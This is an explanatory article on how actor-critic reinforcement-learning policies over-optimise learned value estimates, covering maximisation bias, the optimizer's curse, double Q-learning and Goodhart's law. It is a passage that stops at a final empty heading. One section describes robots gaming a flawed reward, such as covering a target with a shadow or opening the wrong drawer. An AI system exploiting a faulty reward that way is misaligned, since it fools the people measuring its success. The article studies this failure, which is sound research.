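# Over-optimising learned value estimates in actor-critic reinforcement learning

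## What is a learned value estimate, and how does a policy get optimised against it?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning that aims to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. Actor-critic methods do this with two learned functions. The actor, or policy, picks an action in each situation. The critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the training algorithm shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates. Because the critic learns from limited data, its estimates contain errors, and the actions with the highest estimates tend to be ones it greatly overestimates. A policy that picks these actions can earn less reward than the policy it started from, even when the reward function is exactly the one its designers wanted. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or say that the policy exploits the critic.

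*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot whose policy proposed several movements at each decision. The robot carried out the one with the highest value estimate from the critic. On one group of tasks, going from 4 proposals to 16 nearly doubled the predicted advantage of the chosen movement over the average proposal, from 0.224 to 0.446, while the success rate fell from 10.4% to 0.6%. Without the critic, the same policy succeeded 75.4% of the time.

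### Returns and Q-functions

Suppose a robot has to slide a puck onto a mark 80 cm away. The state *s* is the remaining distance, and the action *a* is the length of the next push, from 0 to 120 cm. The reward *r* is 1 when the puck stops on the mark and 0 otherwise, and a push that overshoots ends the attempt. Together with a rule for how the state changes after each action, a starting state and a discount factor γ, these form a Markov decision process, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes as the setting for the whole field. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

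The return is the sum of rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by γ:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the policy π pushes the puck 20 cm at a time, or the remaining distance if that is shorter. The puck reaches the mark on the fourth push, so the discounted return is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the puck slides unpredictably, the policy's true return is the average over many attempts.

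The Q-function, written Qᵖ(s,a) for a policy p, is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. A 40 cm push from the start, followed by the usual 20 cm pushes, reaches the mark in three steps, so its Q-value is 0.81. An 80 cm push has a Q-value of 1, and a 90 cm push has a Q-value of 0. These values differ only because of the first push, since the same policy chooses any later ones. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the expected return from following the policy in the same state, which for the 40 cm push is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081.

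The learner isn't given this function, so it has to estimate it. It could run the policy many times and average the returns, but returns vary between attempts and are complete only when an attempt ends. *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (Manivannan and Venkataraman, 2026) gives variance as the reason for using a critic, since a learned estimate Q̂(s,a) has lower variance than the raw returns. But the estimate can be systematically wrong.

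### How a critic learns

Critics learn from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next:

Qᵖ(s,a) = E[ r + γ Qᵖ(s′,a′) ], with a′ drawn from the policy in the next state s′.

In the puck task, the 40 cm push earns no immediate reward and leaves 40 cm to go. A 20 cm push from there is worth 0.9, and multiplying that by the discount factor of 0.9 gives the 0.81 found above.

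Temporal-difference learning turns the equation into a training rule. It takes a recorded step (s, a, r, s′), computes the target y = r + γQ̂(s′,a′), and changes the critic's parameters to shrink the squared gap between Q̂(s,a) and y. Using the critic's own estimate for the next state in the target is called "bootstrapping". Any error in that estimate passes into the target, multiplied by γ. If the critic values the 20 cm push at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the target for the earlier push is 0.54. If the critic values it at 1.2, more than any sequence of pushes could earn, the target is 1.08.

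Levine and colleagues explain that repeating this procedure converges on the true Q-function when a table stores a separate value for every state and action and the updates are exact. Convergence is not guaranteed with neural networks. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) made the procedure work with networks in DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which uses two techniques from earlier work on Atari games. A replay buffer stores past steps and supplies random batches of them, so that consecutive, highly similar steps do not dominate an update. Target networks, which are slow-moving copies of the actor and critic, compute the critic's target. Without them, every update to the critic would also shift its target, and training would easily diverge.

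With μ for the actor, primes on Q̂ and μ for the slow copies, and B for the number of steps in a batch, the critic update is:

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Q̂′(s′ᵢ, μ′(s′ᵢ))

minimise (1/B) Σᵢ ( yᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ,aᵢ) )²

After each update, the target networks' weights θ′ move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current networks' weights θ: θ′ ← τθ + (1−τ)θ′. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the target networks, learning was very poor in many of their environments.

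### How the actor climbs

With a handful of possible actions, an algorithm can simply look up which has the highest Q̂. Continuous actions rule that out. Even three settings for each joint of a seven-jointed arm make 2,187 combinations, and a fresh numerical search at every time step is too slow. DDPG trains an actor to do the search in advance. Write φ for the actor's parameters and α for the step size:

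φ ← φ + α · (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ₐQ̂(sᵢ,a) · ∇ᵩμ(sᵢ), with the first gradient taken at a = μ(sᵢ).

The factor ∇ₐQ̂ is the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the critic's estimate, and ∇ᵩμ converts that direction into a change in the policy's parameters. Silver and colleagues proved in 2014 that this formula gives the gradient of the policy's actual performance if the true Q-function replaces Q̂. With a learned critic, the formula matches that gradient only where the critic's slope with respect to the action is correct.

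In the puck example, the critic's predicted value can keep rising after the true return has dropped. Suppose the recorded data contain only pushes between 10 and 40 cm. Longer pushes are better in that range, and a critic fitted to the data may well continue the upward slope beyond 40 cm, where pushes are out-of-distribution actions and it has to extrapolate. The actor then lengthens its push, and the true return rises from 0.729 to 1 as the push reaches 80 cm. At 81 cm the puck overshoots and the return is 0, but the predicted value is still rising, so the actor continues towards 120 cm.

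An actor can learn a good policy from an inaccurate critic. Lillicrap and colleagues compared DDPG's value estimates after training with the returns it earned in test episodes. The estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, but DDPG still learned good policies on the harder tasks. The actor's improvement depends on whether Q̂ slopes the right way near the actions under consideration, which it can do even when its values are far too high or too low.

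### Other ways of applying the pressure

DDPG trains the actor and critic together, so the actor's choices affect the critic's targets. One can also train the critic first, freeze it, and then use it to choose actions, a step called policy extraction. Policy extraction can use gradient steps on the policy's parameters, and the optimisation pressure grows with the number of steps. Two other methods do not change the parameters.

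Best-of-N draws N actions from a base policy π̂ and takes the one with the highest estimate:

a = argmax Q̂(s,aᵢ) over a₁, …, a_N drawn from π̂.

Increasing N increases the optimisation pressure. The method needs only the critic's ranking of the candidates, not gradients, and every candidate is an action the base policy might have taken anyway. The robot above shows that the method can still be unsafe, because a policy that generates continuous movements will occasionally produce a very unusual one, and drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is such a movement.

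Critic guidance intervenes while the policy is still generating an action. It suits flow policies, which start from random noise and turn it into an action over a series of small steps, each along a learned velocity v. In the version by Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, each step at time t (running from 0 to 1) first extrapolates from the half-formed action aₜ to a guess at the finished one, then adds the critic's gradient at that guess to the velocity:

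â = aₜ + (1−t) v(s,aₜ,t)

next a = aₜ + δ [ v(s,aₜ,t) + (1/β) ∇Q̂(s,â) ]

Here δ is the step length, and 1/β is the guidance weight, which sets how strongly actions are optimised against the critic. The method extrapolates to a finished action because the critic was trained only on finished actions, so its gradient at a partly generated one is unreliable.

Experimenters can hold the critic fixed and vary only the optimisation method. *OVOGO* (2026), for instance, compares policy training with best-of-N using the same frozen critic and the same budget of eight candidates, so a difference in success reflects what training adds to selection.

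All these methods move behaviour away from some reference policy, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π̂) = E[ log π(a|s) − log π̂(a|s) ], with a drawn from π.

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours actions that π̂ rarely takes. If the base policy pushes 20 cm nine times in ten and 40 cm once in ten, a policy that always pushes 20 cm has a divergence of 0.11 from it, and one that always pushes 40 cm has a divergence of 2.30. Many methods maximise the estimate minus β times this divergence. In each state the best policy for that objective has a closed form, which Zhou and colleagues take as their starting point:

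π(a|s) ∝ π̂(a|s) · exp( Q̂(s,a)/β )

With the Q-values above, the probability of the 40 cm push rises from 0.10 to 0.20 when β = 0.1, and to 0.997 when β = 0.01. A small β therefore means high optimisation pressure. The exponential magnifies an error in Q̂ exactly as much as a real advantage of the same size.

### Where the data come from

A strictly online algorithm updates its policy on data that the current policy has just collected. Off-policy algorithms such as DDPG also reuse data from earlier policies, but they keep collecting new data. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, collected once by a behaviour policy that may be unknown, and does not interact with the environment until training is over. Some authors call this "batch" learning, a term that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids because it can also cover methods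 that collect new data between batches.

DDPG adds random noise to its actor's choices while it collects data, so a robot that has drifted up to pushing the puck 80 cm will soon overshoot and record a return of 0, which lowers the critic's estimate. An offline learner never tries those pushes. Zhou and colleagues argue for keeping the policy near the behaviour policy because real experience never corrects the values that an offline policy exploits.

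Much of the offline evidence comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of fixed datasets, typically of about a million steps, each paired with a simulator for testing the finished policy. The simulator is needed because estimates of a new policy's return from logged data alone are not yet reliable enough to serve as a benchmark. The tasks include mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and driving, but the most familiar are Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in which a simulated body walks or runs. Their "random" datasets come from an untrained policy and their "medium" datasets from one whose training stopped early. The "medium-replay" datasets contain everything in the replay buffer up to that point, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix expert and weaker behaviour.

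Results on D4RL appear as a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

In D4RL, uniformly random actions score 0 and a reference expert scores 100. For HalfCheetah, the two reference returns are −280.18 and 12,135.0, according to *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so a score of 50 corresponds to a return of about 5,927. A policy that outperforms the expert scores above 100. The formula uses undiscounted returns, whereas a critic usually predicts discounted ones, so subtracting a D4RL score from a predicted value does not give the critic's error.

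### Wrong critics and wrong rewards

Over-optimisation of a critic is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, two of which apply directly to critics. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as with the 120 cm push. The other two variants involve interventions that change the causal link between measure and goal, or a second agent with its own aims.

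The law covers a different failure as well, in which the reward itself is wrong. Suppose the puck robot earned its reward from a camera that registers success whenever something dark covers the mark, and suppose the arm could cover the mark with its own shadow. A perfect critic would then assign the shadow trick a high value, and it would be right to, since the trick does earn the reward. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots in this position. It optimises policies against learned models that score success from images, and checks the outcome from the simulator's internal state, which those models do not receive. In one task the robot must open a middle drawer by at least 54 mm, and the experimenters watch for policies that pull a partly open upper drawer further out instead. (The paper uses "critic" for the learned reward, which is not the usage here.)

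More experience distinguishes the two failures. Each new attempt at the shadow trick earns another reward and confirms the critic's estimate. An attempt at the 120 cm push earns nothing, so a critic that trains on it has to lower its estimate. Further data could therefore in principle correct the critic when the reward is right, provided that the data include the actions it misjudges and that the network can represent their true values. More data labelled by the faulty camera won't correct the camera's errors. In offline training, no new data are collected, so neither failure can be corrected this way, and a policy that exploits its critic will look as good by the critic's estimates as one that has found a better way to push.

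## Why does choosing the highest estimate tend to choose an overestimate?

A critic can be right on average about every action and still overestimate the one it ranks highest. Suppose the puck robot has two pushes to choose from, each truly worth 0.81, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. If the two errors are independent, both estimates are too low only a quarter of the time. The higher estimate is therefore 0.91 three times in four and 0.71 otherwise, which averages 0.86, or 0.05 more than either push is worth.

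### The expected maximum

The same thing happens with any number of actions. The highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate of any particular action, and this stays true after averaging over the errors. So the expected maximum is at least as large as the expected estimate of every action, including the best one:

E[ maxₐ Q̂(s,a) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ Q̂(s,a) ]

If each estimate is unbiased, the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best action. The two are equal only when the same action has the highest estimate whatever the errors are. Otherwise, the highest estimate is too high on average, which is called maximisation bias.

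Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989 that has no separate actor, puts this maximum into every target. Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate, so the target is y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′,a′). Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for a state with n equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Rescale the errors to run from 0 to 1. The chance that all n of them fall below y is then yⁿ, which gives the largest an average of n/(n+1). Undoing the rescaling gives

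expected maximum error = 2ε · n/(n+1) − ε = ε(n−1)/(n+1)

With ε = 1, the average overestimate is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of actions grows. The target multiplies it by the discount factor, so with ten actions and γ = 0.9 the target is 0.74 too high on average.

The bias is largest when all actions have equal true values. If the best action's true value exceeds the next best by more than 2ε, no error can change which estimate is highest, and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in navigation tasks, because many small movements lead to about equally good positions, and closer to zero in games, because there are often few good moves.

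Bootstrapping then adds up the bias from successive steps. If every update contributes the full amount c = ε(n−1)/(n+1), an estimate k steps before the goal is too high by γc + γ²c + … + γᵏc. As k grows, this approaches γc/(1−γ), which is 7.4 in the example with ten actions. In Thrun and Schwartz's simulated navigation task, where no return could exceed 1, one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more.

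A neural network moves only part of the way towards its target at each update, so each update adds only part of the target's bias to the estimate. Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* that one small gradient step leaves the estimate too high by about ηγδ‖∇Q̂(s,a)‖², where η is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, δ is the amount by which the expected maximum is too high, and the gradient is with respect to the network's parameters.

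Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that a function approximator's errors are generally not independent, since the same parameters produce the estimates for many actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on the overestimate that does not require independence. If m actions have equal true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C > 0, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). With ten actions and C = 1, this bound is about 0.33, and it is reached when nine estimates are 0.33 too high and the tenth is 3 too low.

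Errors do not have to be random to cause overestimation. For each of ten equally good actions, Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a polynomial to exact true values at a different set of states. The highest of the ten curves still lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials matched all the sampled points but produced larger overestimates between them.

### The optimizer's curse

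Decision analysts met the same problem when choosing between projects by their estimated worth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, called the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value "disappointment", and showed that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

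Q̂(i) − Q(i) ≥ Q̂(i) − Q(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − Q(b)

The left inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as i, and the right one holds because i has the higher estimate. The last expression averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

When options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. This gap keeps growing as options are added, though more and more slowly, because normal errors have no upper limit. This effect alone would have raised the predicted advantage when Kim and colleagues went from 4 proposed robot movements to 16, even if all the movements had been equally good. It would not have lowered the success rate, because that requires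 the critic to prefer movements that are actually worse.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, and later found a mistake in the simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the disappointment at Δ = 1 from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. At Δ = 2, the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time, and the disappointment is still 0.21 standard deviations.

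The bias also depends on how the errors are correlated. Plans for developing an oil field may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there, and an error in it raises or lowers every plan's estimated value together. In the puck example, if the two estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the chosen one is as likely to be too low as too high, and the bias disappears. If they are always wrong in opposite directions, the chosen one is always 0.1 too high, so the bias doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

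So far, every option's estimate has been equally noisy, and choosing the highest is still sensible in that case. It can be a bad strategy when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covered AI alignment, gives an example of five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard error of $2, and five that each lose $20, whose estimates have a standard error of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, one of the losing actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. A similar problem is likely with a critic, because its errors tend to be larger for out-of-distribution actions than for familiar ones.

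Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation and then choose the highest result. Combining them moves noisy estimates further toward the prior than precise ones. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the assumed noise are correct. Arbital objects that a wide enough search will find any cases where either is wrong.

### Choosing with one estimate, evaluating with another

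Maximisation bias arises because the same error both helps an action win and inflates the value it receives afterwards. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated the two steps. His algorithm keeps two tables of estimates, Q̂ᴬ and Q̂ᴮ, and uses each recorded step to update one of them at random. To update table A, it picks the next action with A and takes that action's value from B:

a* = argmaxₐ Q̂ᴬ(s′,a)

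y = r + γ Q̂ᴮ(s′,a*)

If B's estimates are unbiased and independent of A's, the errors that led A to pick an action do not affect B's estimate of its value. The expected value in the target is an average of the true values of the actions A might pick, so it cannot exceed the value of the best action. It is lower than that if A sometimes picks a worse action. For example, if A picks a push worth 0.81 four times in five and one worth 0.729 the rest of the time, the average is 0.79, a slight underestimate. If the actions are equally good, there is no bias.

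Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette. A player could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing and receive $0. This is close to Thrun and Schwartz's worst case, with many actions of almost equal value and very noisy payouts. After 100,000 trials with a discount factor of 0.95, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. When the learning rate shrank more slowly, the estimates were still about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster, without significantly underestimating them.

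Van Hasselt and colleagues later adapted the idea to DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Their Double DQN picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with DQN's existing target network. In the six games they plotted, DQN's predicted values ended consistently above the discounted returns its trained policies earned, and in some games far above. Double DQN's predictions were much closer. The games were deterministic, so random rewards or transitions could not have caused DQN's overestimation.

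### An actor that only follows the slope

DDPG's actor follows the critic's slope instead of computing a maximum over actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this also favours overestimates under certain conditions.

They compare two updates from the same policy p. The real update follows the slope of the critic Q̂ and produces a policy π_crit. The hypothetical update follows the slope of the true function Qᵖ, which the learner does not have, and produces π_true. Both updates change the policy's parameters by the same distance α. With expectations over the states that p visits, the argument has three inequalities:

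1. E[ Q̂(s, π_crit(s)) ] ≥ E[ Q̂(s, π_true(s)) ]

2. E[ Qᵖ(s, π_true(s)) ] ≥ E[ Qᵖ(s, π_crit(s)) ]

3. E[ Q̂(s, π_crit(s)) ] ≥ E[ Qᵖ(s, π_crit(s)) ]

Inequality 1 holds because π_crit took the steepest route up the critic, and inequality 2 because π_true took the steepest route up the true function. Inequality 3 is the conclusion that the critic overestimates the policy trained on it. Getting there requires a further assumption, that the critic does not underestimate π_true on average:

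E[ Q̂(s, π_true(s)) ] ≥ E[ Qᵖ(s, π_true(s)) ]

The critic's estimate for π_crit is then at least its estimate for π_true, which is at least the true value of π_true. Since the true value of π_true is at least that of π_crit, the critic's estimate for π_crit is at least the true value of π_crit.

Suppose the puck robot now chooses both the length and the angle of its push. The true value rises by 1 for each unit of extra length and does not change with a small turn. The critic has the slope for length right but wrongly adds 0.75 for each unit of turn to the left. With α = 0.1, the hypothetical update adds 0.1 to the length, and both the true and predicted values rise by 0.1. The real update adds 0.08 to the length and turns the push left by 0.06. The predicted value rises by 0.125, but the true value rises by only 0.08. If the critic was exactly right about the original push, it overestimates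 the new one by 0.045.

The step has to be small because a gradient gives the steepest direction only at the starting point. Over a longer step, the critic's gradient may change, and the critic's estimate for π_true could end up higher than its estimate for π_crit, which would break inequality 1. The true function's gradient can also change, which could break inequality 2. The proof therefore needs α to be below two thresholds, one for each function, and nobody can calculate the threshold for the true function without knowing that function.

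Without the assumption about underestimation, the conclusion can fail. Lower every one of the critic's values in the example by 0.2. The slopes do not change, so the actor makes exactly the same update, but the critic now underestimates the new push by 0.155. Inequalities 1 and 2 still hold, and adding them together gives a weaker result that needs no assumption about the critic's overall level:

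E[ Q̂ − Qᵖ ] at π_crit ≥ E[ Q̂ − Qᵖ ] at π_true

In the lowered example, the critic underestimates both actions, with errors of −0.155 and −0.2. The actor still moves towards the action that the critic rates too favourably compared with the other.

DDPG updates do not have a fixed length, since a steeper slope produces a larger step. For that case, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stricter condition that the critic is exactly right on average, both for the current policy and for policies a short way along the hypothetical update. The critic's slope in that direction then matches the true slope, so the critic's steepest slope must be at least as great. Both versions of the proof concern the value of changing one action and then returning to the old policy, not the true return of the new policy.

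### Measuring and bounding the bias

The overestimation from a single update could be tiny and still satisfy the proof, so Fujimoto and colleagues measured how much DDPG accumulated over a million time steps on Hopper and Walker2d. At intervals, they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. For comparison, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer and averaged the discounted returns. The critic's estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

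Double DQN's solution hardly helped in actor-critic learning, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target networks were too similar to give independent estimates. Training two actors with two critics, as in the original double Q-learning, reduced the overestimation but did not remove it, because the critics shared a replay buffer and each appeared in the other's targets. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the lower of two critics' estimates in the target, a method they called clipped double Q-learning.

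DDPG has long since given way to newer algorithms, but *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning for control. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, derived a limit on how much one update can add in soft actor-critic methods, which reward a policy for keeping its actions varied. Their policies choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q̂/β), where a small β again means high optimisation pressure. The maximum in the target becomes a smoothed one, β log ∫ exp(Q̂(s′,a′)/β) da′. If the critic's errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², they multiply the average of exp(Q̂/β) by at most exp(σ²/2β²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β and the discount factor gives

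overestimation per update ≤ (γ/2β) · E[ maxₐ′ σ²(s′,a′) ]

With γ = 0.99, β = 0.1 and a largest σ of 0.2, the limit is about 0.2. Halving β doubles it, and doubling the errors quadruples it. Özalp treats a higher actor learning rate as equivalent to a smaller β, because the policy then exploits more of the critic's current estimate at each update. The limit can be far above the actual bias. It depends on the noisiest action available in the next state, even if the policy almost never takes that action. It also grows without bound as β approaches zero, whereas Thrun and Schwartz's bias for a true maximum never exceeds γε.

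## When does further optimisation lower the true return instead of merely ceasing to help?

Maximisation bias makes predicted values too high, but it does not by itself make the policy worse, because the action the critic ranks highest may still be the best one. Whether more optimisation helps or harms depends on how often the critic makes very large errors and whether its errors favour worse actions.

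### Errors unrelated to the true value

Suppose a base policy proposes actions whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The critic's estimate of each is the true value plus an independent normal error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average a high estimate is half true value and half error. Best-of-4 sampling, which takes the action with the highest estimate out of four, gives an average estimate of 1.46 and an average true value of 0.73. Best-of-16 gives 2.50 and 1.25, and best-of-100 gives 3.55 and 1.77. The true value keeps rising with more samples even though the overestimate also grows.

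Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to be correlated with the true value. Write σ_Q² for the variance of the true values, σ_e² for the variance of the errors and c for their covariance. The average true value of actions with estimate u is then

E[ Q | Q̂ = u ] = u · (σ_Q² + c) / (σ_Q² + σ_e² + 2c)

If the true value and the critic's error are jointly normal, the expected true value is a linear function of the estimate, so it either keeps rising with the estimate or falls from the start. It falls only if the covariance between true value and error is strongly negative. For example, if the true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra unit of estimate lowers the expected true value by 0.25 units. Such a critic already tends to rank the base policy's ordinary actions backwards, which a test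 on ordinary data would reveal. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest estimate remains the best strategy when the estimate and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated.

The correlation between estimate and true value shrinks among the selected actions. In the example with equal variances, it is 0.71 over all actions and 0.30 among the 1% with the highest estimates. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law, because the average true value keeps rising even as the correlation approaches zero.

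When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high estimate most likely comes from one huge error and indicates very little about the action's true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For a normal error, going from 4 to 8 standard deviations divides that chance by about 50 billion. Doubling x divides it by less than 6 if the error follows a power law in which the chance is proportional to x^−2.5.

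Kwa and colleagues proved that, in this situation, as a threshold on the estimates rises, the average true value of the actions above it falls back to the average for all actions. The theorem requires independent errors with a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and true values with a sufficiently lighter tail. They also proved that if the errors are independent with tails lighter than any exponential, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected actions grows without limit as the threshold rises.

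El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, plot a case in which true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law. With the x^−2.5 law and a smallest error of 0.001, actions with estimates above 1.01 have an average true value of 0.98, because most of them are very good actions with small errors. The average falls to 0.64 for estimates above 2 and to 0.52 for estimates above 10, barely better than the 0.5 average of actions picked at random. It falls because the best action needs an error of 9 to reach an estimate of 10 and the worst needs an error of 10, and these errors are almost equally rare.

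Only about one action in 73 million has an estimate above 2 in this example, so best-of-N would not find one at any practical N. An actor that follows the critic's gradient might, because it does not rely on the base policy to sample the action. Whether real critics have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues found scores consistent with light tails in two learned reward models for language, but did not test critics.

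Errors that are independent of the actions' true values cannot make the selected actions worse on average than the base policy's, however heavy the tails of the error distribution. A better action needs a smaller error for its estimate to reach any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Independent errors therefore cannot explain why the robot that Kim and colleagues tested did so much worse with its critic than without it.

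### Errors that favour worse actions

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the worst action has the highest estimate. It concerns a learned reward for a language model's outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for a critic's estimates of actions:

| Action | Chance that the base policy proposes it | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
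| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The critic's estimates correlate at 0.88 with the true values across the base policy's proposals, because C is rare and the critic ranks A and B correctly. An action drawn from the base policy is worth 0.74 on average. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.84, mostly by choosing A over B. With 32 candidates, C is among them almost half the time, and the average drops to 0.66. As the number of candidates grows further, the average approaches 0.4, the value of C, the worst action.

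Selection can lower true value even when errors average zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which this holds at every level of true value, and the variance is also the same at every level, but the worst actions have the heaviest-tailed errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected actions falls without limit. In a related construction by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors accompany low true values, and selection drives the true value to its minimum. The fall is faster when the power law has a somewhat lighter tail, so lighter tails are not always safer when errors and true values are related.

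A more ordinary reason that learned critics overvalue bad actions is that their errors grow with distance from the data, even without randomness. Suppose an action is a single number a with true value a − a², and the critic has learned the estimate a − 0.25a². The actor starts at a = 0, and the data lie between 0 and 0.1.

| a | Predicted value | True value | Critic's slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
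| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0975 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The critic's error is 0.75a². Within the data it is at most 0.0075, which a little noise in the recorded returns would hide. At a = 0 the critic's slope is exactly right, so the first steps bring real improvement. The true value peaks at 0.25 when a = 0.5, but the critic's slope there is still 0.75, so the actor continues past the peak. At a = 1 all the improvement is gone. The actor stops at a = 2, where the critic has its maximum. The predicted value there is 1 and the true value is −2.

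With gradient steps of size 0.1, the actor updates its action by a ← a + 0.1(1 − 0.5a). The predicted value rises at every step, but the true value is highest after 6 steps. After 14 steps the policy is worse than before training, and after 50 its true value is −1.56.

### The errors that matter are errors of comparison

If we subtract 5 from every estimate in this example, the critic underestimates every action between 0 and 2. At a = 2, it predicts −4, while the true value is −2. The actor still ends at a = 2 because the critic's slopes are unchanged. If the critic had instead learned a − a² + 100, every estimate would be 100 too high, but the actor would stop at a = 0.5, the best action.

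The harm comes from the critic wrongly ranking a = 2 above a = 0.5. The critic ranks every pair of actions between 0 and 0.5 correctly, so testing its rankings on the recorded actions would reveal no mistakes.

This argument applies when a frozen critic is used to compare actions in the same state. If the critic is still learning, bootstrapping carries errors in one state's values into the estimates for the actions that lead there. An error that is the same for every action in a state but differs between states can then change which of those earlier actions ranks highest.

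Methods that weight actions instead of taking the top one also depend on more than the ranking of the estimates. For example, a policy proportional to π̂(a|s) · exp(Q̂(s,a)/β) depends on the sizes of the differences between estimates. Multiplying every estimate by 10 does not change the ranking, but it has the same effect as dividing β by 10. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which analyses policy-gradient training on imperfect rewards, describes another way that ranking the best option correctly may not be enough. If a bad output has an estimated reward above the policy's current average, training can stall near it, even though the best output has a higher estimate. The true reward then rises more slowly than it would have with an accurate estimate of the bad output.

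### Which kinds of Goodhart's law are these?

Independent errors, whether normal or heavy-tailed, produce the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. Within this category, the effect of further optimisation depends on the error distribution. The true value keeps rising if the errors are normal, but it can fall back to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

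The critic that learned a − 0.25a² is an example of the extremal kind, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two. In "model insufficiency", the learned relationship is approximately right where there are data but fails elsewhere. One of their examples is a low-degree polynomial that fits well because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. In a "change in regime", the true relationship changes beyond some boundary. The puck robot crosses such a boundary at 80 cm, so even a critic that had learned the correct rule for shorter pushes would be wrong about a push of 81 cm.

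### From one action to a whole policy

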